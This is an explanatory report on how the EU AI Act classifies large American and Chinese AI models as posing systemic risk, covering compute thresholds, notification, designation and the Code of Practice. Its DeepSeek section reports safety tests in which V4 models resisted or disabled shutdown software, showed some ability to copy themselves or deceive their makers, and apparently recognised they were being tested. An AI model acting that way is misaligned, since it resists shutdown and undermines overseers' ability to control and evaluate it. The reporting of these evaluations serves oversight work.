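# How the EU classifies American and Chinese AI models as posing systemic risk

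## The EU's systemic-risk class and who decides on it

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Much of the Act deals with AI systems in particular uses, such as recruitment or credit scoring. Chapter V covers the large models that many such products run on. It defines a class of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and puts extra duties on the companies behind them, wherever those companies are headquartered. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises the class and can add a model to it by its own decision. An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules for the separate category of "high-risk AI systems" but did not change the articles on the systemic-risk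 class.

### The Act's terms

*Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. Large language models are the usual example, since the same model can draft a letter, translate a contract and write computer code. Chapter V concerns the trained model that produces a chatbot's answers, not the chatbot itself, which is an AI system built on the model.

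Generality is hard to measure, so the Commission uses computing power as a stand-in. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The guidelines allow for exceptions, because a model above the threshold may be narrow and one below it may be quite general.

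A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. Training a model takes an enormous number of these steps, so their total roughly measures the computing used. A machine that does a billion billion of them every second would reach 10^23 in about 28 hours and 10^25 in almost four months. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in the systemic-risk class.

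The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. A provider can be a public authority as well as a company. A firm that adapts another company's model does not usually become a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, it does so only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can authoritatively interpret the Act, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them.

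Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The Commission counts access through an API (an interface that lets other software call the model), a download, a cloud service, or an app that contains the model. It also counts use within the provider's own company if that use is essential to a product or service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU. A recital of the Act, an explanatory paragraph before the articles, exempts purely internal use that does neither, although it then describes systemic-risk models as a more serious case.

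The Act defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, significantly affect the EU market, and be able to spread widely along the chain of businesses that build on a model. The effect on the market can come from the models' reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. The European Commission's explainer *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples a model that makes chemical or biological weapons easier to develop, an autonomous model that escapes its operators' control, and large-scale discrimination or disinformation.

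High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This definition compares a model with others, without setting a fixed level of ability or mentioning weapons, hacking or any other dangerous skill. A model that once led the field may fall well short of the standard a couple of years later without having changed, and a new model that equals the leaders meets it immediately, even if its makers believe it is harmless. The 10^25 threshold stays the same unless the Commission changes it, and in spring 2026 the Commission's fact page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* described it as under review.

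The two definitions do not fit together perfectly. Systemic risk has to be specific to capabilities at the frontier, but according to the Commission's 2024 explainer, some models behind the frontier may also pose systemic risks because of their reach, their scalability, or their "scaffolding", the tools and software that people attach to a model to make it more capable. The Act deals with this by letting the Commission designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced ones. The Commission has a good deal of discretion in deciding what "equivalent" means.

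### Who decides

The European Commission decides which models belong to the systemic-risk class. The preamble to the 2026 amendment restates that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models, so no national regulator can classify or clear one. Article 3 defines the AI Office as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office in the Act as a reference to the Commission, although press reports often describe the Office as if it were an independent agency. The Office's staff receive notifications, request documents and organise tests, and the Commission adopts the legal act that follows. National authorities can ask the Office to obtain information from a model provider when they need it for their own supervision.

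The 2026 amendment gave the Office new powers to supervise AI systems, chiefly those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a lawyers' note on the changes, lists inspections and periodic penalty payments among the new powers. The amendment did not extend these powers to the models themselves, so a company that sells a chatbot running on its own model deals with the Office under two different sets of rules.

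The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can warn the Commission about a model by issuing a formal notice called a qualified alert. Under *Article 52*, on the European Commission's website, the Commission may designate a model after such an alert or on its own initiative, but an alert does not oblige it to act. The member states are represented by the European Artificial Intelligence Board. The Commission must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion when it judges whether a code of practice covers the duties on model providers, but Article 52 gives the Board no part in designating a particular model. A government that wanted to keep a domestic company's model out of the class, or to have a foreign rival's model included, would therefore have to persuade the Commission.

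The AI Office may not have enough staff for this work. The 2026 amendment added a provision that the Office must have adequate resources, subject to the EU's budget procedure, and its preamble calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. These additions suggest that lawmakers did not think the Office was already well staffed.

Other governments have bodies that test the same models. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce. Britain has the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. China's nearest counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is closer to a network of universities and research institutes than to a single testing laboratory. Article 52 does not mention any of these bodies. The Commission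 can read what they publish, but it does not need their agreement to classify a model from their country.

### Why the Act reaches American and Chinese developers

Article 2 applies the Act to every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the market in the Union, whether the provider is in the Union or in a "third country" (any state outside the EU). EU rules for toys and machinery work the same way. Products sold in Europe must meet them wherever the manufacturer is based.

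A provider from outside the EU has one duty that a European provider lacks. Under Article 54, it must appoint an authorised representative in the EU, in writing, before its model goes on the market. The representative verifies that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation and met its other obligations, keeps a copy of that documentation available for ten years after the model's release, and supplies information when the AI Office makes a reasoned request. The Office may address the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it, so it always has a contact within the EU. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must give up the mandate and immediately tell the Office why. Such a resignation would be a useful early sign to the Office of trouble at a company whose staff and servers are on another continent.

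Providers of free and open-source models need no representative if they publish the model's weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), its architecture and information on how to use it. This exemption ends if the model presents systemic risks. A Chinese laboratory might therefore lawfully release an open-weight model without a representative, and the Commission might designate it as posing systemic risk some months later. The laboratory would then have to appoint a representative after the release, although Article 54 requires the appointment before it.

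Apart from the requirement for a representative, the Act treats providers the same regardless of nationality, and it has no category of "non-EU model". The same chapter covers the French developer Mistral and its American competitors. The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) listed Mistral with Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies whose models the rules cover. If Mistral trains a model with more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes systemic risk, as it would for a model from California. To the extent that the class consists of American and Chinese models, it is because American and Chinese companies train models on that scale.

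### In the class, designated, or found to be dangerous

A headline that the EU "considers a model a systemic risk" can describe different situations, and in the simplest one the Commission has made no decision. A model with high-impact capabilities automatically falls into the class under the Act, which presumes that a model has those capabilities if its training compute exceeds a threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will be met, and may argue at the same time that its model is an exception. If the Commission rejects the argument, the provider's extra duties apply from the moment the model crossed the threshold, not from the date of the Commission's reply.

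A designation, by contrast, is a formal decision about one named model. The Commission bases it on criteria in an annex to the Act, and can also designate a model when it learns that the model poses systemic risks and nobody has notified the Commission about it. To have a designation lifted, the provider can ask for a reassessment no earlier than six months after the decision, and must give detailed, objective and new reasons.

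The Commission can have a model evaluated, and the evaluators might conclude that it would give real help to a person trying to culture a pathogen or break into a power grid. Neither route into the systemic-risk class requires such a finding. Of the situations described in this section, only this one resembles what AI developers mean by a capability threshold. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish safety frameworks that describe dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company undertakes to apply once a model has them. An EU classification usually doesn't contradict a company's assessment under its framework, though people sometimes conclude that Brussels has contradicted the company or caught up with it. A company can truthfully report that its model falls below every danger threshold in its framework while the same model is in the EU class because of the size of its training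 run. Test results still matter in some cases, since a provider can use them to argue that its model is an exception, and a bad result could prompt the Commission to look at a model that is not yet in the class.

### Duties and dates

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to the businesses that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source releases. Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, with no relief for open-source releases. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, whether they arise from development, release or use. It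 must track and document serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. For AI systems, Article 3 defines serious incidents as those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse. Providers can show compliance by following the voluntary Code of Practice or by other means that the Commission finds adequate.

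These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. During the first year, the AI Office offered to work closely with providers that had signed the Code, and promised not to treat them as having broken their commitments if they had not carried out all of them immediately. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including by fines. Providers of models that were already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A few weeks before the rules began to apply, The Star reported that companies had until August 2026 to comply, but that is when enforcement began. The provider of a model released in September 2025 had to comply fully from the model's first day on the EU market, although the Commission could not fine it until August 2026.

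The Digital Omnibus neither suspended nor deferred the obligations on general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Most coverage described the Omnibus as a delay to the AI Act, which it was for high-risk AI systems. The extra year for older models matters less with every release, because the leading developers replace their flagships within months and each new model must comply as soon as it is placed on the market.

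### Has the Commission designated any model?

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets and other confidential information. The list should contain every model in the class, including those that entered without any decision. The Commission's main pages on general-purpose models do not show that it has published one. In October 2026 its page for Article 52, which carried the amended text, linked to its guidelines but to no list. The FAQ and the fact page, as they stood in the spring of that year, named no model as belonging to the class. The fact page gives an e-mail address for providers' notifications but no information about which notifications have arrived.

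A list or decision could still exist. The Commission could have announced one elsewhere, and Article 52 sets no deadline for publishing the list. For now it would be wrong to say either that any model has been designated or that the Commission has never used the power. Without a visible list, outsiders have to judge whether a particular American or Chinese model is in the class from estimates of its training compute and whatever its provider discloses.

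## American flagship models: classified by training compute

Published estimates put several of the very large models trained by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI well above the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations. Such a model ordinarily enters the systemic-risk class when the company calculates its own training compute and notifies the Commission.

### Notifying the Commission

In principle the Commission would use benchmarks and other technical tools to establish whether a model has high-impact capabilities, but in practice it presumes them from training compute. It can add benchmarks through a delegated act, which amends or fills in details of an existing law, but it had not done so when it issued its guidelines in July 2025. So for a company training its own model from scratch, only the compute threshold triggered a notification.

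Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer should estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The two weeks normally begin long before the model reaches that threshold, because companies reserve the chips before starting a training run of that size. A company that settled its plan for such a model on 1 March and began training on 1 April would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, before training started. A company whose estimate is below the threshold need not notify, but it should track its compute during and after training in case the total exceeds 10^25.

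The notification gives the estimated number of operations to two significant figures (the Commission's example is 2.3 × 10^25) and explains how the company arrived at it, including any approximations. The company does not have to describe what the model can do unless it wants to contest the classification.

Companies that were already training such models when the rules began to apply had until 16 August 2025 to notify the Commission. None of the five American companies seems to have made a notification public, so outsiders cannot tell which of them met the deadline. If a company does not notify, the Commission can designate its model as posing systemic risk and, since August 2026, fine the company.

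### Arguing for an exception

A company's most promising argument for an exception is that its model does not match the most advanced ones and so lacks high-impact capabilities. The company bears the burden of proof and should supply benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. The European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the number of parameters, the training techniques and the tools the model is expected to use. The arguments must "manifestly" call into question the presumption that the model has such capabilities, a standard that the EU's Digital Markets Act also uses and that ByteDance has tested in court. The Commission also considers how far the training compute exceeds the threshold, so the argument is harder to make for the largest models.

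Safeguards, such as refusals to assist with weapons or limits on access to vetted customers, do not help a company avoid classification. The Commission holds that a model with such safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the company must continue to assess and reduce. The safeguards count towards meeting the duties that come with classification.

Before rejecting a company's arguments, the Commission sends it a draft decision, and the company can respond and see its file. The final decision must give reasons. Article 52, on the European Commission's website, sets no deadline for the Commission's answer, and the systemic-risk duties apply in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when the company is told. The company must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the acceptance change substantially, or if its information turns out to have been seriously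 incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision, and it can also designate the model later on other grounds.

This procedure is of little use to the makers of flagship models, because a company that advertises its new model as the best available would struggle to argue to the Commission that it trails the field. The procedure is more useful to companies with less capable models. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 operations in 2026, for example, would probably be some way behind the leading ones, and ordinary benchmark scores could show this.

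### Counting the operations

The general rule is to count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of text or other data. Fine-tuning, the further training that follows, also counts. So does the computing used to produce synthetic data (training material written by a model), unless that data is publicly accessible. The Commission includes data that is later discarded, so a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten counts the computing for all 100, since it needed them all to find the ten. The same reasoning should cover the many attempts a model generates while learning by trial and error, although the guidelines do not explicitly mention that case.

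A company need not count toward the total any compute used for safety tests and other evaluations, for failed experiments that produced only knowledge, or for training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score another model's answers. It can also leave out the compute that went into a larger "parent" model whose outputs it used for distillation, an exclusion that matters more for DeepSeek than for the companies discussed here. Every operation that is counted has the same weight, whatever the precision of the numbers. The title of *EU AI Act News* (2026), a July 2026 update from the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions new guidance on general-purpose models, so the Commission may have since refined some of these rules.

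The guidelines offer two ways to make the estimate. One starts from the hardware. The company multiplies the number of chips (N), the running time in seconds (L), the peak speed of each chip (H) and the average share of that speed actually achieved (U):

C = N × L × H × U

Suppose a company trains a model on 20,000 chips, each with an effective speed (H × U) of 4 × 10^14 operations a second. That is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 running at 40% of its peak, which the Commission takes as 989 trillion operations a second. Together the chips perform 8 × 10^18 operations a second, so they would reach the 10^25 threshold in 1.25 million seconds, or about 14.5 days. A two-week deadline counted from the first day of training would run out at about the same time. At the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples, the same chips would pass the threshold in under 12 days.

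The other method starts from the model. For many large language models, the total is approximately six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, the word fragments that the model reads:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 405 billion parameters would reach 10^25 operations after about 4.1 trillion tokens. This estimate excludes data generation and other work outside the training passes, so a company that does a lot of either has to add that compute separately.

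Either way, the European Commission accepts an estimate that the company believes to be accurate to within 30%, so the second significant figure in a notification is unreliable. A company could also honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold, for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25, just above it.

Outsiders have less information when they do similar sums for released models. *Epoch AI*, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, has estimated the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4. The German trade article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports an estimate for Meta's Llama 3 405B from the Austrian regulator RTR. The last column shows how long the 20,000 chips in the example would need for each model.

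| Model | Estimated training compute | Multiple of the threshold | Time on 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about 2 × 10^25 | 2 | 29 days |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | about 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 | 55 days |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | about 5 × 10^26 | 50 | about 2 years |

GPT-4 is close enough to the threshold that a large error in the estimate of its training compute could put it on the other side. Grok 4's estimate would have to be 50 times too high for the presumption of systemic risk not to apply. Companies rarely publish exact totals for closed-weight models, including Google's and Anthropic's flagships, but the Commission should have those figures from the companies' notifications.

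### New versions and modified models

The Commission treats a model's large pre-training run and everything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model. If a company puts an existing base model through another round of training and sells the result under a new name, the Commission treats it as an update of the old model. It also adds up the computing from every round, so a model that took 9 × 10^24 operations at first and 2 × 10^24 in later rounds has crossed the threshold. A provider might dispute this for training after release, because the recital that explains the threshold refers to work done "prior to deployment", but the guidelines expect providers to track the total throughout the model's life.

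This view also affects deadlines, because the European Commission applies the extra time for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 to the model's whole lifecycle. A version released in 2026 could therefore still get the extra time if its maker built it on a base model that was already available in the EU in July 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the cut-off. Whether OpenAI's duties for it began that day depends on whether it came from a new pre-training run, which customers cannot tell from the product.

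AIAL, an Irish research group that checks whether providers publish the required summaries of their training data, plans to distinguish between models differently from the Commission. According to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, it plans to treat Luna and Sol, two OpenAI variants, as separate models that each need a summary, because it considers both to be large frontier models with systemic risks. That would give the public more information about each product. The Commission's approach spares companies from starting again with every release, but it leaves them to say where one model ends and the next begins.

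Under the one-third rule, a company that modifies another company's systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the class's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3 405B, that limit is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations on the published estimate, which is above the threshold for the class itself. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications currently go that far. If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the Act's threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For a model the size of Grok 4, the limit would be around 1.7 × 10^26 for a company that knew the original total and fifty times lower for one that could not determine it, so a developer's secrecy about its training can make a customer subject to these duties sooner.

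If an American developer clearly excludes the EU market and another company still builds the model into a product sold there, the other company becomes the provider. Paul, Weiss, an American law firm, noted that the Commission gave no guidance on how a developer should express the exclusion.

### Is compute the right test?

Critics object that the number of operations used in training reveals little about what a model can do. According to *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an efficient model below the threshold may have more dangerous capabilities than an inefficient one just above it. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Epoch explains that OpenAI could gain more by extending the later stages of training on a smaller model than by making pre-training larger. The 10^25 threshold counts operations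 in pre-training and the later stages equally, although an operation in the later stages can improve a model much more.

The presumption of systemic risk does not count computing at the time of use. Many recent models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they usually do better on hard tasks when the user allows them more computing. A model can therefore become more capable in practice with no change in its training compute. The Commission could take this into account when it designates a model individually, since its criteria go beyond training compute.

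The threshold can also cover too many models. In December 2024 the European Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. As chips improve, that cost falls and more companies reach the threshold, while the leading models move further above it. The Act's standard moves with the most advanced models, so a fixed threshold matches it less well every year. On current estimates, raising the threshold to 10^26 operations would remove the presumption from GPT-4 and Llama 3 405B but not from Grok 4. But a higher threshold would also miss more of the efficient models that worry critics.

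The best argument for the compute test is that a company can apply it before the model exists. The company can't benchmark a model it hasn't trained, but it already knows how many chips it has reserved. Early warning matters most for open-weight releases. According to recital 112, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the necessary measures may be harder to put in place once such a model is out. Compute is also a single figure that a company can estimate from its own records, whereas a capability score depends on the choice of test and on how hard the testers try.

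The test's defenders can also point out that it only creates a presumption, so errors in either direction can be corrected case by case. The Commission called training compute "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities when it explained the lower threshold of 10^23. Article 51 directs the Commission to adjust the thresholds and add benchmarks when advances such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary.

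The Commission has done some of the groundwork for a change. Between September 2024 and June 2025 its science service, the Joint Research Centre, coordinated a worldwide pool of experts, and in October 2025 it announced six studies from this work. One deals with compute thresholds. Others propose ways to identify high-impact capabilities, examine the use of safety benchmarks, and consider a model's reach as a criterion for systemic risk. Another sets out a framework for judging whether a modified model is new by changes in its behaviour, whereas the guidelines rely on the one-third rule. The Joint Research Centre presented the studies as input to future policy, and they do not change the law.

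The Commission's timetable suggests that it may change the compute threshold before it develops alternatives. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. The note prioritised a review of the threshold in 2026 and gave less priority to systemic-risk criteria, although it was unclear whether those would have to wait until after 2026. A revision would have little practical effect on the American flagships, since a model at fifty times the threshold would be in the class under almost any plausible revision. It would matter more to companies that train with less compute or are a year or two behind.

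### The Code of Practice

A provider of a systemic-risk model has to show that it meets the duties described earlier, usually by signing the Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts drew up the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters concern all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter concerns only those with systemic-risk models. A provider can sign only some of the chapters, and there is no deadline for signing.

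In September 2026, the European Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM, plus xAI, which had signed only the safety chapter. Meta was not on the list. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies were among the first to sign, so the list has become shorter, and the page gives no reason.

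Meta declined to sign the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path. xAI similarly criticized the parts it had not signed as "overreach", TechInformed reported. Because xAI accepted the chapter on systemic risk, it must show by other means only that it meets the transparency and copyright duties, while Meta must do so for the systemic risk duties as well.

Signing the Code does not change a model's classification or relieve the company of any duty. It mostly affects how closely the AI Office watches. The Office concentrates on whether signatories follow the Code, and the Commission may treat the commitments they have carried out as a mitigating factor when setting a fine. A company that has not signed must report its own measures and explain why they are enough, for instance through a point-by-point comparison with the Code. It may also receive more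 requests for information and for access to test its model. Paul, Weiss described the Code as the only safe harbour available, which is slightly overstated because, under Article 53, complying with harmonised European standards creates a legal presumption of conformity, while following the Code does not. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the American administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

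The safety chapter requires a signatory to set out in advance, in a written framework, which systemic risks it would accept, and then to assess its model against those criteria. If it judges the risks unacceptable, it must reduce them before continuing development, release or use. It might add safeguards, restrict who can use the model, hold back the release or withdraw a model already on the market. It then repeats the assessment. Much depends on the company's own criteria and how honestly it applies them, which is one reason the AI Office's power to check matters.

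The Code also governs who makes such judgements inside a company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of one of the Code's commitments, covers four responsibilities that a signatory must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The signatory must also give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power.

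Anthropic limited Claude Mythos to vetted partners because it feared misuse, particularly in cybercrime, and wanted defenders to have time to prepare. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal commentary, treats this as the kind of staged access that the guidance on reducing systemic risk recommends. Such limits could help Anthropic meet its duties under the Code, but they could not remove Mythos from the systemic-risk class, because the Commission disregards safeguards when it classifies a model.

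The AI Office has begun to use its powers against providers, though it is not yet clear whether signatories are treated more leniently. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) gives the date as 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) gives 24 August. One set of requests concerned safety, security and independent testing. The Commission has not named the recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president responsible for technology, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office.

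## DeepSeek: classifying a Chinese open-weight model by Commission decision

The compute presumption is enough to classify a model trained with fifty times the threshold of 10^25 operations, if its developer counts them honestly. DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou, China, is a harder case. It became famous in early 2025 after saying that it had spent far less on chips than OpenAI and Anthropic, and it publishes its models' weights for anyone to download. If one of its models rivalled the best American ones but took fewer than 10^25 operations to train, it would be classified as posing systemic risk only if the Commission designated it.

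DeepSeek's older figures show how a large model can stay below the threshold. The company reported that it trained V3, its main model at the time, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. The formula for language models therefore gives

C ≈ 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

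or about a third of the threshold, before any later training. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed about 6 × 10^25 operations, and the Act would have presumed systemic risk.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, an updated V4 Pro in August and V4.1 Flash in October. Their training compute is not publicly established. A model that used 50 billion parameters per token would cross the threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens, a little over twice as many as V3 was trained on, so V4 could plausibly be on either side of it. If V4 is above the threshold, DeepSeek had to notify the Commission, as an American company would; otherwise, the Commission has to make the case for classification itself.

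### How a designation starts

Article 51 allows the European Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by the criteria in Annex XIII. Under Article 52(4), the Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

The Commission can act on its own initiative, without a complaint, starting from benchmark results or a tip. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the Commission had opened a complaints tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other firms' models. The Commission meant these for reports of suspected breaches of the Act, but a report could also alert it to a model that nobody had notified it about.

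The scientific panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began. Article 90 lets it alert the AI Office when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The panel must give its reasons, describe the facts and name a contact at the provider. The Commission informs the member states' Board before it uses its investigative powers in response. Article 52(4) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. An alert based solely on a Chinese model having caught up with the leading models would not fit that wording, but the Commission could consider the same facts on its own initiative.

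Under the compute presumption, a company that trains a model with more than 10^25 operations has to show why the model is an exception. To designate a model, the Commission itself has to show that the model belongs in the class, which is harder when the developer discloses little about its training.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had designated a DeepSeek model or any other Chinese model. The Commission sent information requests to Chinese companies in August, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), but such a request neither classifies a model nor establishes a breach. The Commission's designation of ChatGPT on 31 August 2026 is not a precedent. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, the Commission made that decision under the Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms,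 because ChatGPT's search function had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. That law also requires companies to assess "systemic risks", but there the term refers to risks from a service, such as the spread of illegal content.

### V4 against the Annex XIII criteria

Annex XIII lists seven criteria, which the Commission can amend through delegated acts. The Annex gives them no weights, so a model need not score highly on all seven.

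| Criterion | What is publicly known about V4 | What is unknown or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Anyone with the released weights can count them | Little |
| Quality or size of the training data | DeepSeek's general description of its data sources | The exact sources, and whether other companies' models produced any of the data |
| Training compute, or its cost, time or energy use | No confirmed total | Whether it exceeds 10^25 operations |
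| Input and output modalities | Text, including computer code | Whether every version is limited to text |
| Benchmarks and evaluations, including autonomy and access to tools | Strongest open model at coding in April 2026, behind the American leaders; two outside safety assessments that autumn | How close the latest versions are to the leading models across many tasks |
| Reach in the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Some European companies use DeepSeek models | The number |
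| Registered end users | Very heavy use on one developer platform | The number, in the EU or worldwide |

Tests place V4 near the frontier but not clearly at it. DT Next's *AI Hegemony* cited results from Vals AI, which tracks model performance, showing that the April preview wrote code much better than every other open-source system and was about level overall with Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.6. Both trailed the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models at coding, though the gap was narrowing. On those results, the Commission would have to argue that a model slightly behind the leaders is still "equivalent", and no EU court has yet decided how large a gap that word allows.

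Two Chinese groups tested later versions for safety. DeepSeek paid for one of the studies, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, agreed a fee in advance that did not depend on the results, and gave DeepSeek no power to revise or veto the findings. According to dnoticias.pt's *Modelo de inteligência artificial da DeepSeek resistiu a tentativas de desativação* (2026), the August version was substantially safer than the April one and showed only limited ability to copy itself or deceive its makers, although it sometimes resisted being shut down. Concordia also warned that malicious users with enough technical skill could bypass the safeguards.

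Fangcun AI, a Beijing group with no funding from DeepSeek, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash through its public interface. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reported that the model, when warned that it was about to be shut down, disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. The figure fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told the model to allow shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use.

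If V4 were classified as posing systemic risk, these results would matter a great deal, because its provider would have to reduce such risks. They are weaker grounds for the classification itself. Annex XIII mentions a model's level of autonomy, but classification depends on whether V4 is as capable as the most advanced models, and a fairly weak model can also resist being switched off.

DeepSeek's reach may be the better argument for designation. Fangcun found that in the week after its release, V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. It processed about 33.6 trillion tokens there that week. That figure is worldwide, and token counts are a poor guide to the number of users, since one automated agent can use as many tokens as thousands of people chatting. The evidence from Europe is anecdotal. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”*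 (2026) described European companies switching to Chinese models to save money and to run them on their own machines. One example was Floxy, an Estonian firm that cut its costs by about 92% by switching to DeepSeek V3.

The presumption of high market impact at 10,000 registered business users fits open-weight models poorly. A company that downloads V4 and runs it on its own servers need not register with DeepSeek, and a company that uses V4 through OpenRouter registers with OpenRouter. The Annex doesn't specify whose registrations count. If only registrations with DeepSeek count, DeepSeek could have tens of thousands of European business users but only a few hundred registered ones. The Commission could still find that the model had a high impact on the market, but it would have to prove this without the presumption.

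Annex XIII also has no criterion for openness. A model's classification does not formally depend on whether people can download it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, unless the Commission treats these facts as part of the model's reach.

### Distillation

In distillation, engineers send a stronger model a very large number of questions and train their own model to imitate the answers. The new model gains some of the abilities that another company paid to develop, so its own training compute understates what it can do.

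The Commission's counting rules do little to correct for this. They leave out the training of the stronger model, and although generating the answers presumably counts as producing synthetic data, it takes little compute. Suppose a developer collects 10 million answers of 2,000 tokens each from a model that uses a trillion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter for each token, producing the answers takes

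2 × 10^12 × (10^7 × 2,000) = 4 × 10^22

operations, or 0.4% of the threshold. Even a hundred times as many answers would add only 4 × 10^24.

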